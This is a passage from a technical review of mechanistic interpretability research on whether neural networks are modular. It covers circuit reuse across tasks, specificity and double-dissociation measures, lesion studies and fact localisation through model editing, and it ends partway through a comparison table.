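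Lan and colleagues also ablated the heads of these sequence circuits in Llama-2-7B while the model did two-digit arithmetic. The model failed on 92% to 100% of addition and subtraction prompts, compared with 33% and 20% after random ablations. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But their prompts involve sequences or mathematics, so the model might also need the same heads for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani make this objection to the earlier work on reuse in general, since a part can appear in two circuits either because the tasks share an algorithm or because every task needs it.

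### Operations that combine

If networks build tasks from reusable operations, it should be possible to combine circuits into new ones. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or repeating a string. For each operation, they searched the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks for the smallest set of activations that still reproduced the model's behaviour.

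Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols overlapped by 0.42, whereas two random sets of their size would overlap by about 0.09. Yet the reversing circuit solved only 1% of the swapping prompts. The circuit for repeating a string overlapped by 0.27 with the one for copying it, but solved 90% of the copying prompts. Overlap is therefore a poor predictor of whether one circuit can perform another's task.

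Mondorf and colleagues then merged circuits and tested them on "echo" prompts, which require repeating only the last symbol of a string. The circuit for repeating solved 6% of these prompts and the circuit for reversing solved none, but the merged circuit solved 78%. The merged circuit contains more of the model, which could help by itself, but size can't fully explain the results, since accuracy on reversing fell from 96% to 10% after the merger. The researchers suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the activations towards a state that the model already uses for one of its trained tasks. If so, the result shows that the circuits interact usefully, but not that echoing consists of repeating plus reversing.

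Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for reuse in patterns of activity instead of lists of parts. They trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks similar to those of Yang and colleagues. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it after it disappears, and responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. The network stores the direction in a ring attractor, a ring of stable states to which nearby activity returns, with one position for each direction. It uses the same ring for both tasks, and in each it places its activity at the position for the required response. The researchers call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif.

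A small network might share motifs across tasks only because it lacks room for separate ones. Driscoll and colleagues therefore trained networks almost ten times as large and removed the noise, but these networks also shared motifs. In networks whose neurons could only have positive activations, clusters of neurons implemented the motifs, and ablating a cluster impaired some computations but not others. Trained networks also learned new tasks quickly by rearranging existing motifs. These networks are modular, but their modules correspond to operations that many tasks use, such as memory.

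Similar activity does not prove a shared mechanism. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, a 2026 follow-up that uses the same 15 tasks, describes two small networks with identical activity. In one, a disturbance to a unit's neighbour spreads to that unit, and in the other it does not. The ablations are therefore an important part of the case for motifs.

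### Testing whether a circuit belongs to its task

Li and Subramani compared related and unrelated tasks to test whether circuits are specific to each one. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing sentences with the right name, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. The five models were Qwen3 4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

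Each task had 1,000 prompts, and each prompt's circuit was the highest-scoring 10% of parts. The scores came from attribution patching with integrated gradients and, separately, from relevance patching, which computes the gradient by modified rules to bring the estimate closer to the effect of real patching. The task's circuit S consisted of every part that appeared in at least a fraction P of the prompt circuits. The main results use P = 50%.

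This procedure can yield a circuit for the task even if different prompts rely on mostly different parts. Li and Subramani therefore propose consistency as a further criterion, alongside necessity, sufficiency and specificity. They measure it as

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C| / |C|,

where C is the circuit for one prompt and the vertical bars count parts. Suppose three prompts have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. At P = 50%, the task circuit is {A, B, C}. It covers three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 67%. At P = 100%, only A and B remain, and reuse is 50%.

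They measure necessity by setting the task circuit and, separately, its matched random control set to zero:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

Suppose the intact model scores 90%. If ablating the control set lowers the score to 70% and ablating the circuit lowers it to 25%, necessity is (70 − 25)/90 = 0.5.

The next table gives the results, with specificity gaps in percentage points of accuracy.

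| Parts and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The component circuits found with integrated gradients are consistent and necessary but not specific. Ablating a task's own circuit, such as the one for addition, does real damage to that task, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much. With relevance patching, the small gap between these two effects is less informative, because ablating a task's own circuit is hardly worse than ablating random components, and a circuit that barely matters to its task can't be very specific to it.

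Neuron circuits show the opposite pattern, in that they are much more specific, in line with Han and colleagues' findings, but inconsistent across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit, which contains the neurons that recur across prompts, has 2,242. The experiment measured specificity only for these recurring neurons, not for the many others that matter for individual prompts.

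In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons and were not both consistent and specific. Their average gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits, with about a tenth as many parts.

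Results on the name task suggest why circuits made of small parts vary between prompts. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the 256 features that recurred across prompts were ablated, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt. A fine-grained description of the task might therefore need a rule for which parts the model uses on each prompt, rather than a fixed list.

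A model can show high consistency without having mastered a task. The researchers also examined OLMo-2-1B at different points in its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Component reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% under a stricter threshold of P = 95%, and then declined. Accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks stayed near chance for most of training, so the components that recurred early on were probably doing general work rather than solving the tasks.

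### What the shared components are

The results for components depend heavily on MLP blocks. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the components has room for almost all of them. The average addition circuit selected by integrated gradients contained 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 attention heads. Circuits in the Gemma models therefore had to look alike, and those for logic and the name task were identical. Ablating two circuits that each contain almost every MLP block would also do nearly the same damage.

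In the Llama and Qwen models, however, the circuits had more room to differ, but their gaps were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, two tasks typically shared about 30 components, and each had roughly 20 to 30 of its own. Li and Subramani tested whether these exclusive components were the task-specific ones. For each pair of tasks, they took only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit (P = 100%), split them into the shared core and those found in only one of the circuits, and ablated each group separately.

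Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, and for three tasks these components were barely necessary. But removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. The method can therefore detect task-specific components, so the lack of specificity elsewhere is harder to attribute to a limitation of the test.

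In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components: 14 of the 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sends 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt. Such heads, called attention sinks, do not seem to pick out anything related to the task. Another head attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the name task. The third attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. The heads therefore seem to be general-purpose, but Li and Subramani did not analyse the MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared components.

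### A fault of the method or real reuse

Li and Subramani give two possible explanations for these results. The tasks may have distinct circuits that discovery methods fail to isolate because a whole head or MLP block is too large a part. Or models may learn reusable operations, which may help them generalise to new situations, in which case the shared core deserves study for its own sake.

The neuron results support the first reading for many of the shared blocks. Apart from the two sets of science questions, no pair of tasks had neuron circuits with a Jaccard overlap above 0.19. Two tasks can thus depend on the same MLP block but mostly on different neurons inside it. Some sharing may remain, since addition and the multiple-choice tasks in Gemma 2 2B still lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were ablated. This figure is hard to interpret because ablating a large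 circuit can damage other tasks just by removing more of the model, and the circuits ranged from 173 neurons for the harder science questions to about 6,900 for the colour questions.

Circuits can also differ in their connections even when they share the same components. Suppose one task sends information from A to B and from C to D, while another sends it from A to D and from C to B. The two circuits share all four components but no connections. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared connections in five models. Arithmetic circuits were similar whether a problem used numerals or number words. These circuits changed when the model had to spell out the same expression without calculating it, so the ability required mattered more than the text. They were also largely separate from circuits for grammar and word meaning. To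 test this separation causally, the researchers kept only the connections of one task's circuit intact while the model did another task, and found little transfer between arithmetic and language.

This evidence weakens the claim that functions share most of their parts, but it supports the idea that parts are reused within a single ability. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reuse goes with better generalisation. They gave 13 models the same sums in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format, they selected the top 1% of MLP neurons and measured the overlap with the model's circuit for numerals. The overlap averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish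 and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 for random sets.

Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the correlation in Italian was not significant. On individual problems written in words, models almost always answered incorrectly when they barely used their numeral circuit. They were more likely to be right when they used it, but still often failed. De Varda and colleagues can't say what the shared neurons compute or why the relationship holds. Understanding a Spanish number word may lead a model both to activate the numeral circuit and to answer correctly, without the shared circuit being the reason it generalises.

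To settle which reading is right, researchers would need to go beyond counting shared parts. They would need to ablate only the neurons or directions inside a shared block that matter for one task, then check whether the model can still do the other. If it can, the overlap came from treating the whole block as one part. If both tasks fail, the block might hold a reusable operation or only basic support. To distinguish these, a researcher could copy the block's intermediate result from one task into the other and check whether the model gives a specific wrong answer predicted in advance. If the operation is reusable, a signal meaning "the second item on the list", taken from the name task, should make the model give the second colour in the colour task. Disrupting basic support would make the model worse at both tasks without producing that particular error.

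The two tasks should also require different kinds of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two yes-or-no tasks, and cautions that the comparison can't separate shared reasoning from shared processing of the answer. The same problem affects the colour and science questions, which share a multiple-choice format and had some of the most similar component circuits.

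The link between reuse and generalisation should be tested separately. If a model can apply its arithmetic to a new format because it reuses the numeral circuit, then setting that circuit's activations to those it has for "44 + 22" should help the model when the same sum appears in Italian words. But those activations may already contain the answer, so researchers would have to supply only the two numbers and the operation, then check that the model computes the sum itself.

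## What a specific intervention effect shows about modularity

Most of the evidence for and against these views comes from experiments in which a researcher alters some parts of a network and one ability declines more than another. To conclude that the parts form a module, the researcher has to measure how uneven the damage is and then rule out other causes of the unevenness.

### One table of damage

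Suppose a language model gets 80% of addition problems right when it writes out the answer, and 45% of questions about capital cities right when it chooses from four options. A researcher ablates two sets of neurons, A and B, separately. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, using invented numbers.

| | Addition | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Set A ablated | 40 | 10 |
| Set B ablated | 4 | 16 |

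The difference between the two drops is 40 − 10 = 30 points for set A and 16 − 4 = 12 points for set B. The ratio of the larger drop to the smaller is 4 for both sets. An interaction score combines all four numbers:

interaction = (40 − 10) − (4 − 16) = 42.

This score is zero when switching from one set to the other changes both tasks' losses by the same amount. By all three measures, set A looks specific to addition and set B to capitals.

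A drop near zero distorts the ratio most. If ablating B lowered addition accuracy by 0.1 points instead of 4, B's ratio would rise from 4 to 160, while its difference would rise only to 15.9 and the interaction to 45.9. In a 1,000-prompt test, 0.1 points is one prompt. One more correct answer after the ablation would leave the ratio undefined, and two more would make it −160.

The difference has the opposite weakness. It is 30 both for drops of 40 and 10 and for drops of 30 and 0, although the model keeps all of its knowledge of capitals only in the second case. The interaction can be large even when one set has no effect. If A's drops were 42 and 0 and both of B's were 0, the interaction would still be 42, although this is only a single dissociation. The double dissociation index in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* would be 0 here because it uses the smaller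 of the two intended losses.

The tasks differ in difficulty, which affects all three measures. Guessing would answer a quarter of the capitals questions correctly, so the model can lose only 20 points there before it reaches chance, compared with about 80 on addition. The next table shows each drop as a share of the points the model could lose.

| | Addition | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Set A ablated | 50% | 50% |
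| Set B ablated | 5% | 80% |

Ablating set A now removes half of each ability, so its difference is 0 and its ratio is 1. The interaction is still (50 − 50) − (5 − 80) = 75, all of it due to set B. A large interaction therefore doesn't mean that both sets are specific.

Rescaling does not fully solve the problem, because accuracy falls only when an answer changes. Suppose the right answer scores 3 units higher than the best wrong answer on every addition problem, but only 1 unit higher on every capitals question. An ablation that cuts both margins by 2 units would leave every addition answer right and make every capitals answer wrong. The effect would look perfectly specific to capitals, even though the ablation damaged both tasks equally.

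Comparing two ablations on the same task avoids comparing tasks of different difficulty. Li and Subramani's specificity gap uses this comparison. The gap is 40 − 4 = 36 points for addition and 16 − 10 = 6 points for capitals. But if A is much larger than B, general damage alone might explain the 36-point gap.

### Specificity and modularity in image models

Specificity can also be measured without comparing tasks. *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability* (Roy, 2025) studies variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and rebuild the image from them. In a disentangled VAE, each dimension controls one factor, such as an object's size or position. Roy changed one dimension at a time and measured the effect on the rebuilt image.

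Causal effect strength is the average distance between the images before and after the change. Intervention specificity measures how concentrated the change is:

specificity = 1 / (H + ε), with H = −Σ p log p.

Here p is each pixel's share of the total squared change, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. H is the entropy, which is high when the change is spread evenly over many pixels. With natural logarithms, a change spread evenly over 100 pixels has an entropy of 4.6 and a specificity of 0.22, while one spread evenly over 10 pixels has a specificity of 0.43. If only one pixel changes, the entropy is 0 and the specificity is 1/ε, which can be very large.

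This measure depends on where the image changes, not on how many factors change. A dimension that controlled only the background colour would score low because the background covers many pixels, while one that altered both the shape and the angle of a tiny object would score high. The size of the change doesn't affect the score either, because p contains only shares.

The results for the VQ-VAE, one of six designs that Roy compared, illustrate the problem. This design replaces each latent value with the nearest entry in a codebook, a limited list of allowed values. On dSprites, a set of simple images of one shape that varies in size, angle and position, the VQ-VAE had an average effect strength of 0.166, compared with 5.0 to 8.2 for the other designs. Its specificity was above 200,000, compared with about 0.19 for the others. Most changes to a latent dimension disappeared when the network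 rounded the value back to a codebook entry, and the few that survived affected only tiny regions of the image. Roy suggests swapping codebook entries instead, as a more natural intervention for this design.

Circuit modularity starts from the input. Roy changed one factor of an image, such as its shape, and recorded how much each neuron in a layer changed. After doing this for several factors, Roy compared the resulting lists:

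modularity = 1 − average of |ρ| over all pairs of factors,

where ρ is the correlation between two lists. The absolute value has odd consequences. Suppose that in a layer of four neurons, a new shape changes the activations by (2, 2, 0, 0) and a new position changes them by (0, 0, 2, 2). The two factors affect entirely separate neurons, but ρ is −1 and the modularity is 0. If the new position changes them by (2, 0, 2, 0) instead, the factors share a neuron, but ρ is 0 and the modularity is 1. The problem is smaller in larger layers. With ten neurons and a different neuron for each factor, the modularity is 0.89.

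The next table gives the results for dSprites. Disentanglement is the standard DCI score, which is higher when each latent dimension carries information about fewer factors.

| Design | Disentanglement | Effect strength | Circuit modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.100 | 8.231 | 0.132 |
| β-VAE | 0.305 | 5.024 | 0.001 |
| FactorVAE | 0.104 | 7.688 | 0.032 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.090 | 8.234 | 0.090 |
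| DIP-VAE-II | 0.171 | 7.881 | 0.041 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.075 | 0.166 | 0.009 |

The β-VAE was the most disentangled design, though its disentanglement was still modest, ranging from 0.157 to 0.471 over three training runs. It was also the least modular. Its modularity of 0.001 means that its responses to different factors were almost perfectly correlated, positively or negatively. One possible cause is a single dimension that changes strongly whichever factor changes, since one very large value can dominate a correlation.

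The two measures sometimes agree. On 3DShapes, a set of coloured scenes, DIP-VAE-II scored highest on both disentanglement (0.867) and modularity (0.802). On photographs of faces, however, it was more modular than the standard VAE (0.676 against 0.241) but less disentangled (0.073 against 0.099). Roy's explanation is that a network can have well-separated circuits that each handle a mixture of attributes, since attributes such as being male and having a beard tend to occur together.

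Even the number of units with a single role depended on the measure. In a preliminary study, Roy judged units by how their activations responded to each factor, and 27% to 59% responded to only one. When Roy later judged them by their effects on the output, 100% had a single role.

### Double dissociations without modules

A double dissociation between tasks is better evidence, but it can also occur without a module for either task. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed this with a network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, compares the results with those of two patients. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. Researchers would traditionally infer that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word.

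Plaut's network learned 40 words. It converted letters into meanings and meanings into sounds, with a layer of hidden units at each step. Another group of units, called clean-up units, moved an approximate meaning towards the exact one. When Plaut removed connections between the letters and the first hidden layer, the network lost mainly abstract words. When he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning, it lost mainly concrete words.

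Every word passed through both places, so neither was a module for one kind of word. The difference arose because Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the recurrent connections, which carry out the clean-up, therefore helped concrete words more, and concrete words depended less on the direct route from the letters.

Bullinaria replies that the dispute is mainly about the word "module". The two places contribute differently, and abstract and concrete words depend on them to different degrees. On this reading, the double dissociation correctly shows that there are two parts with different functions, but it would be wrong to name those functions after the tasks, as "reading abstract words" and "reading concrete words".

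Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued that a network that spreads each function over many units shows only single dissociations. Bullinaria illustrates this with a network with 100 hidden units that learns regular items, which all follow one rule, and irregular items, which have arbitrary answers. The network learned regular items faster and lost them later when damaged, and the same was true of frequent items compared with rare ones. Damage of any kind therefore tended to remove the same items first.

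In smaller networks, a single hidden unit could influence an output more than all the others combined, so removing a few units could produce a dissociation in either direction. These apparent double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, but Bullinaria found that avoiding them can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

But Bullinaria also found an exception in a large network. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, their frequency roughly compensated for their difficulty. Removing a few hidden units or connections then destroyed performance mainly on regular items, while removing many destroyed it mainly on irregular ones. This produced a strong double dissociation in an undivided network. It required a careful balance between frequency and difficulty, but a similar balance may occur naturally, because irregular words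 in real languages tend to be frequent. A researcher who compares light damage to one set of neurons with heavy damage to another could likewise mistake an undivided network for a modular one.

A double dissociation can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions harm two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the losses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 lesions, about 23 would harm the first task at least 20 points more than the second, and about 23 would do the reverse. Reporting only one lesion from each tail would make the network appear to have two modules.

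This objection applies strongly to interpretability, where researchers often search thousands of neurons for those with the largest effects. Testing the chosen neurons on new prompts rules out luck with the original prompts, but a lesion whose effect is unusually uneven compared with those of random lesions will have that uneven effect on new prompts too. Researchers also need to compare the chosen set with the most extreme of many random sets, not just an average one.

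Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover the structure of the mind, though particular patterns of damage can still count against particular theories. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a case study in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system, and argues that even in a modular system, double dissociations typically do not reveal the modules.

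### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the same logic to a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games.

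Some transistors were therefore necessary for just one game. No transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong, however, so it would be misleading for a researcher to call one a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors form simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and the games use these circuits in different ways. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among these three games might well be necessary for a fourth.

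The processor does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The lesions did not reveal them because each game uses many modules at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Tasks for language models also combine several abilities. A logic puzzle, for example, requires reading, memory and answer selection as well as logic. A set of neurons that matters only for the puzzles might therefore perform an operation that the other tasks happen not to need.

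### Redundant copies

Single lesions can also miss a function, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit where either of two parts is enough. Suppose that sets A and B each contain a copy of what the model needs to name capitals, so that ablating either costs nothing but ablating both costs all 20 points. The joint effect is

20 − 0 − 0 = 20,

the loss from ablating both sets minus the two separate losses. A positive value means that each set at least partly compensates for the loss of the other.

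In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) tested how useful joint ablations are, using an artificial system with known redundant parts. Tomaszewski trained a predictive model on the results of some ablations and used it to estimate the effects of others. When the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, the model's average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method identified redundant parts well, but not parts that work only in combination.

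Researchers can't test every pair of neurons in a large model, since 300,000 neurons form about 45 billion pairs. Testing pairs would also miss a function that has three copies. Failing to find specific effects is therefore weak evidence that a network has no modules, unless the researcher can look for backup copies in some way.

### Twelve neurons under closer inspection

Interpretability studies usually compare the chosen neurons with random ones as a safeguard. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that this comparison can establish little. The study responds to a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on neurons, in which the model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 chosen neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91.

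Yavuz's first experiment tested the small model Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capitals, each with two lettered options. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons with large effects and measured the margin, the score of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons also mattered when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and zeroing them lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

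Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons carried information about Paris or any other particular answer, although these results make them look like part of a circuit for recalling capitals. When Yavuz gave them the values they had on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The model needed their signal, but it was nearly the same for every question. Their activations typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a usual size of 2.53. One neuron had the largest effect for all ten questions, including when Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

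The random control missed this because most neurons have little effect on any given answer. A set of neurons can have a larger effect than random neurons without containing the information in question. The 12 neurons might still be specific to questions with lettered options, but testing that would require a different task.

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge, before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested three models, keeping for each model the questions it could answer with a sufficient margin. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

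The next table gives each effect as the median reduction in the margin, as a fraction of the margin's original size. A value above 1 means that the model ranks the bridge above the right answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
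| Effect on the question used to choose the neurons | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect of the same neurons on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Effect of inserting values from an unrelated two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

These neurons are much more specific than those in the first experiment, since they had large effects on their own question and small ones on others. But inserting values from an unrelated question also removed most of the margin, so much of the effect comes from losing the right values and only part from supplying the name "Simba". Supplying the name does contribute, because patching raised the bridge's score by a median of 4.1 units and also lowered the right answer's by 3.7.

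Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found that flipping the answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In Qwen, the full group flipped the answer to 10 questions, and for 3 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

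The original margin explains some of this variation. Across the three models, non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. When an answer is close to flipping, many different small changes can flip it. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test. The models are also small, and Yavuz chose neurons mostly for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination.

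The results show that a set of neurons can change one answer without being a distinct unit. They do not refute the 18-neuron demonstration, which used a larger model and different neurons. Yavuz recommends that researchers report the original margin, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and a control that uses activations from similar questions.

### What model editing shows

Model editing seems to offer stronger evidence, because the researcher predicts the new behaviour in advance. If changing the weights in one layer makes a model place the Louvre in Rome and changes nothing else, that layer would seem to store the fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing and then edited them with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix in a single MLP block.

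Causal tracing is a form of denoising. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers whose restoration raises the probability of "Seattle" the most seem to hold the fact.

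Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They edited 652 facts that the model GPT-J reproduced correctly, each in several layers. In layer 6, the default for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

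ROME's average score for installing the new fact was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. Every block adds to the residual stream, so a block that had no part in recalling that the Louvre is in Paris can still learn to add a strong signal for Rome whenever the Louvre comes up. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control an answer, not that the answer was stored there. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task that resembled tracing more closely. In one, tracing did predict success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

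An edit might still be informative if it changed only its target. Meng and colleagues tested for this by checking facts about similar subjects. For example, after editing a model to give one French speaker a new native language, they checked whether it still gave the right one for Montesquieu. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that this test missed large side effects. In what they call a loud fact, merely mentioning the Louvre after an edit that moved it to Rome could make GPT-2 Medium complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

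Their stricter test puts the edited statement before each question about a similar subject. The table shows the fraction of questions on which GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the one introduced by the edit. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning is ordinary training with a limit on how far the weights can move.

| | Original test | With the edited statement first |
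|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The score falls by 0.20 even without an edit, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read, but it falls by 0.46 with ROME. The most specific method also changes, from MEMIT in the original test to fine-tuning in the stricter one. In terms of the damage table, the harm to other tasks had looked close to zero because the researchers had not tested the prompts that revealed it.

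Whether a successful edit locates a function was still an open question when *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) appeared. The 2026 edits to emoticons and to the numpy and pandas abbreviations partly avoid this problem because the researchers first identified weight components that the original model used for each behaviour. Their case for localization therefore does not rest on the edit alone.

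### Controls that strengthen the inference

The damage table is more informative when it covers more circuits and tasks. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating circuits, recommends ablating every circuit and measuring the effect on every task. If ablating one circuit harms all the tasks, that circuit is probably a shared resource. If many different ablations harm the same task, that task may depend on widely distributed processing or be fragile. Han and colleagues tested every pairing of their 46 tasks in this way, so their result does not depend on one favourable comparison.

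In a large table of circuits and tasks, removing each circuit must harm its own task more than it harms the others. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* applied this standard to a different question, whether particular kinds of information in a language model help predict brain activity. The researchers removed one kind at a time, such as how surprising a word is or where a sentence ends. Only one of 300 double-dissociation tests met the standard, which could easily be luck.

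Random controls should match the original lesion in overall damage as well as in the number of parts removed. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) discusses a lesion that severely damaged a model's general ability to predict text, which made its more specific effects hard to interpret. The paper proposes comparing lesions that cause the same overall loss but remove different parameters, and varying the size of each lesion. For set A, a researcher could ablate a quarter of the neurons, then half, then all of them. If small lesions impair addition more than capitals, but larger ones impair both to a similar degree, the apparent specificity may reflect the amount of damage, as in Bullinaria's network.

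Ablation experiments need controls for the values they insert. Replacing activations with zeros can show that a model depends on a signal, and replacing them with activations from similar prompts can show whether the signal carries information about the particular question. A sufficiency test instead ablates everything outside a candidate set of components. If the model can still add, the set must contain more than a constant signal. Ablating several candidate sets together can then reveal whether some act as backups for others.

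The architecture can also make an intervention's effect specific. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. Ablating an expert harms performance only on the text that the model sends to it, even if the other experts could process that text equally well. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) raises this concern and compares such models with ordinary transformers. A researcher could also send the text to a different expert and check whether the model still performs well on it.

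*The Neuroscience Lens* adds the reverse test, which researchers rarely run. They would train the model to lose a behaviour and observe which parts change, rather than damage a part and observe the behaviour. If set B is responsible for recalling capitals, training the model to forget capitals should change B more than it changes A. But Hase and colleagues' results suggest that training might leave the knowledge in B intact and suppress the answer in a later layer.

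## How the choice of unit, task and threshold changes the verdict

Han and colleagues found that disabling the neurons for reasoning hardly worsened the models' grammar, but Li and Subramani found that disabling the heads and MLP blocks for one task reduced performance on other tasks about as much as on that one. Although both studied transformers trained to predict text, their experiments differ in almost every other respect, and some of these differences could produce opposite results even in the same network.

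The next table compares their designs with three others. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compared tasks that test grammar and word meaning with tasks that require reasoning or knowledge. Kisako and colleagues compared arithmetic with language, and Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits behind a single ability.

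| Study | Unit | Share ablated | Replacement values | Parameters | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
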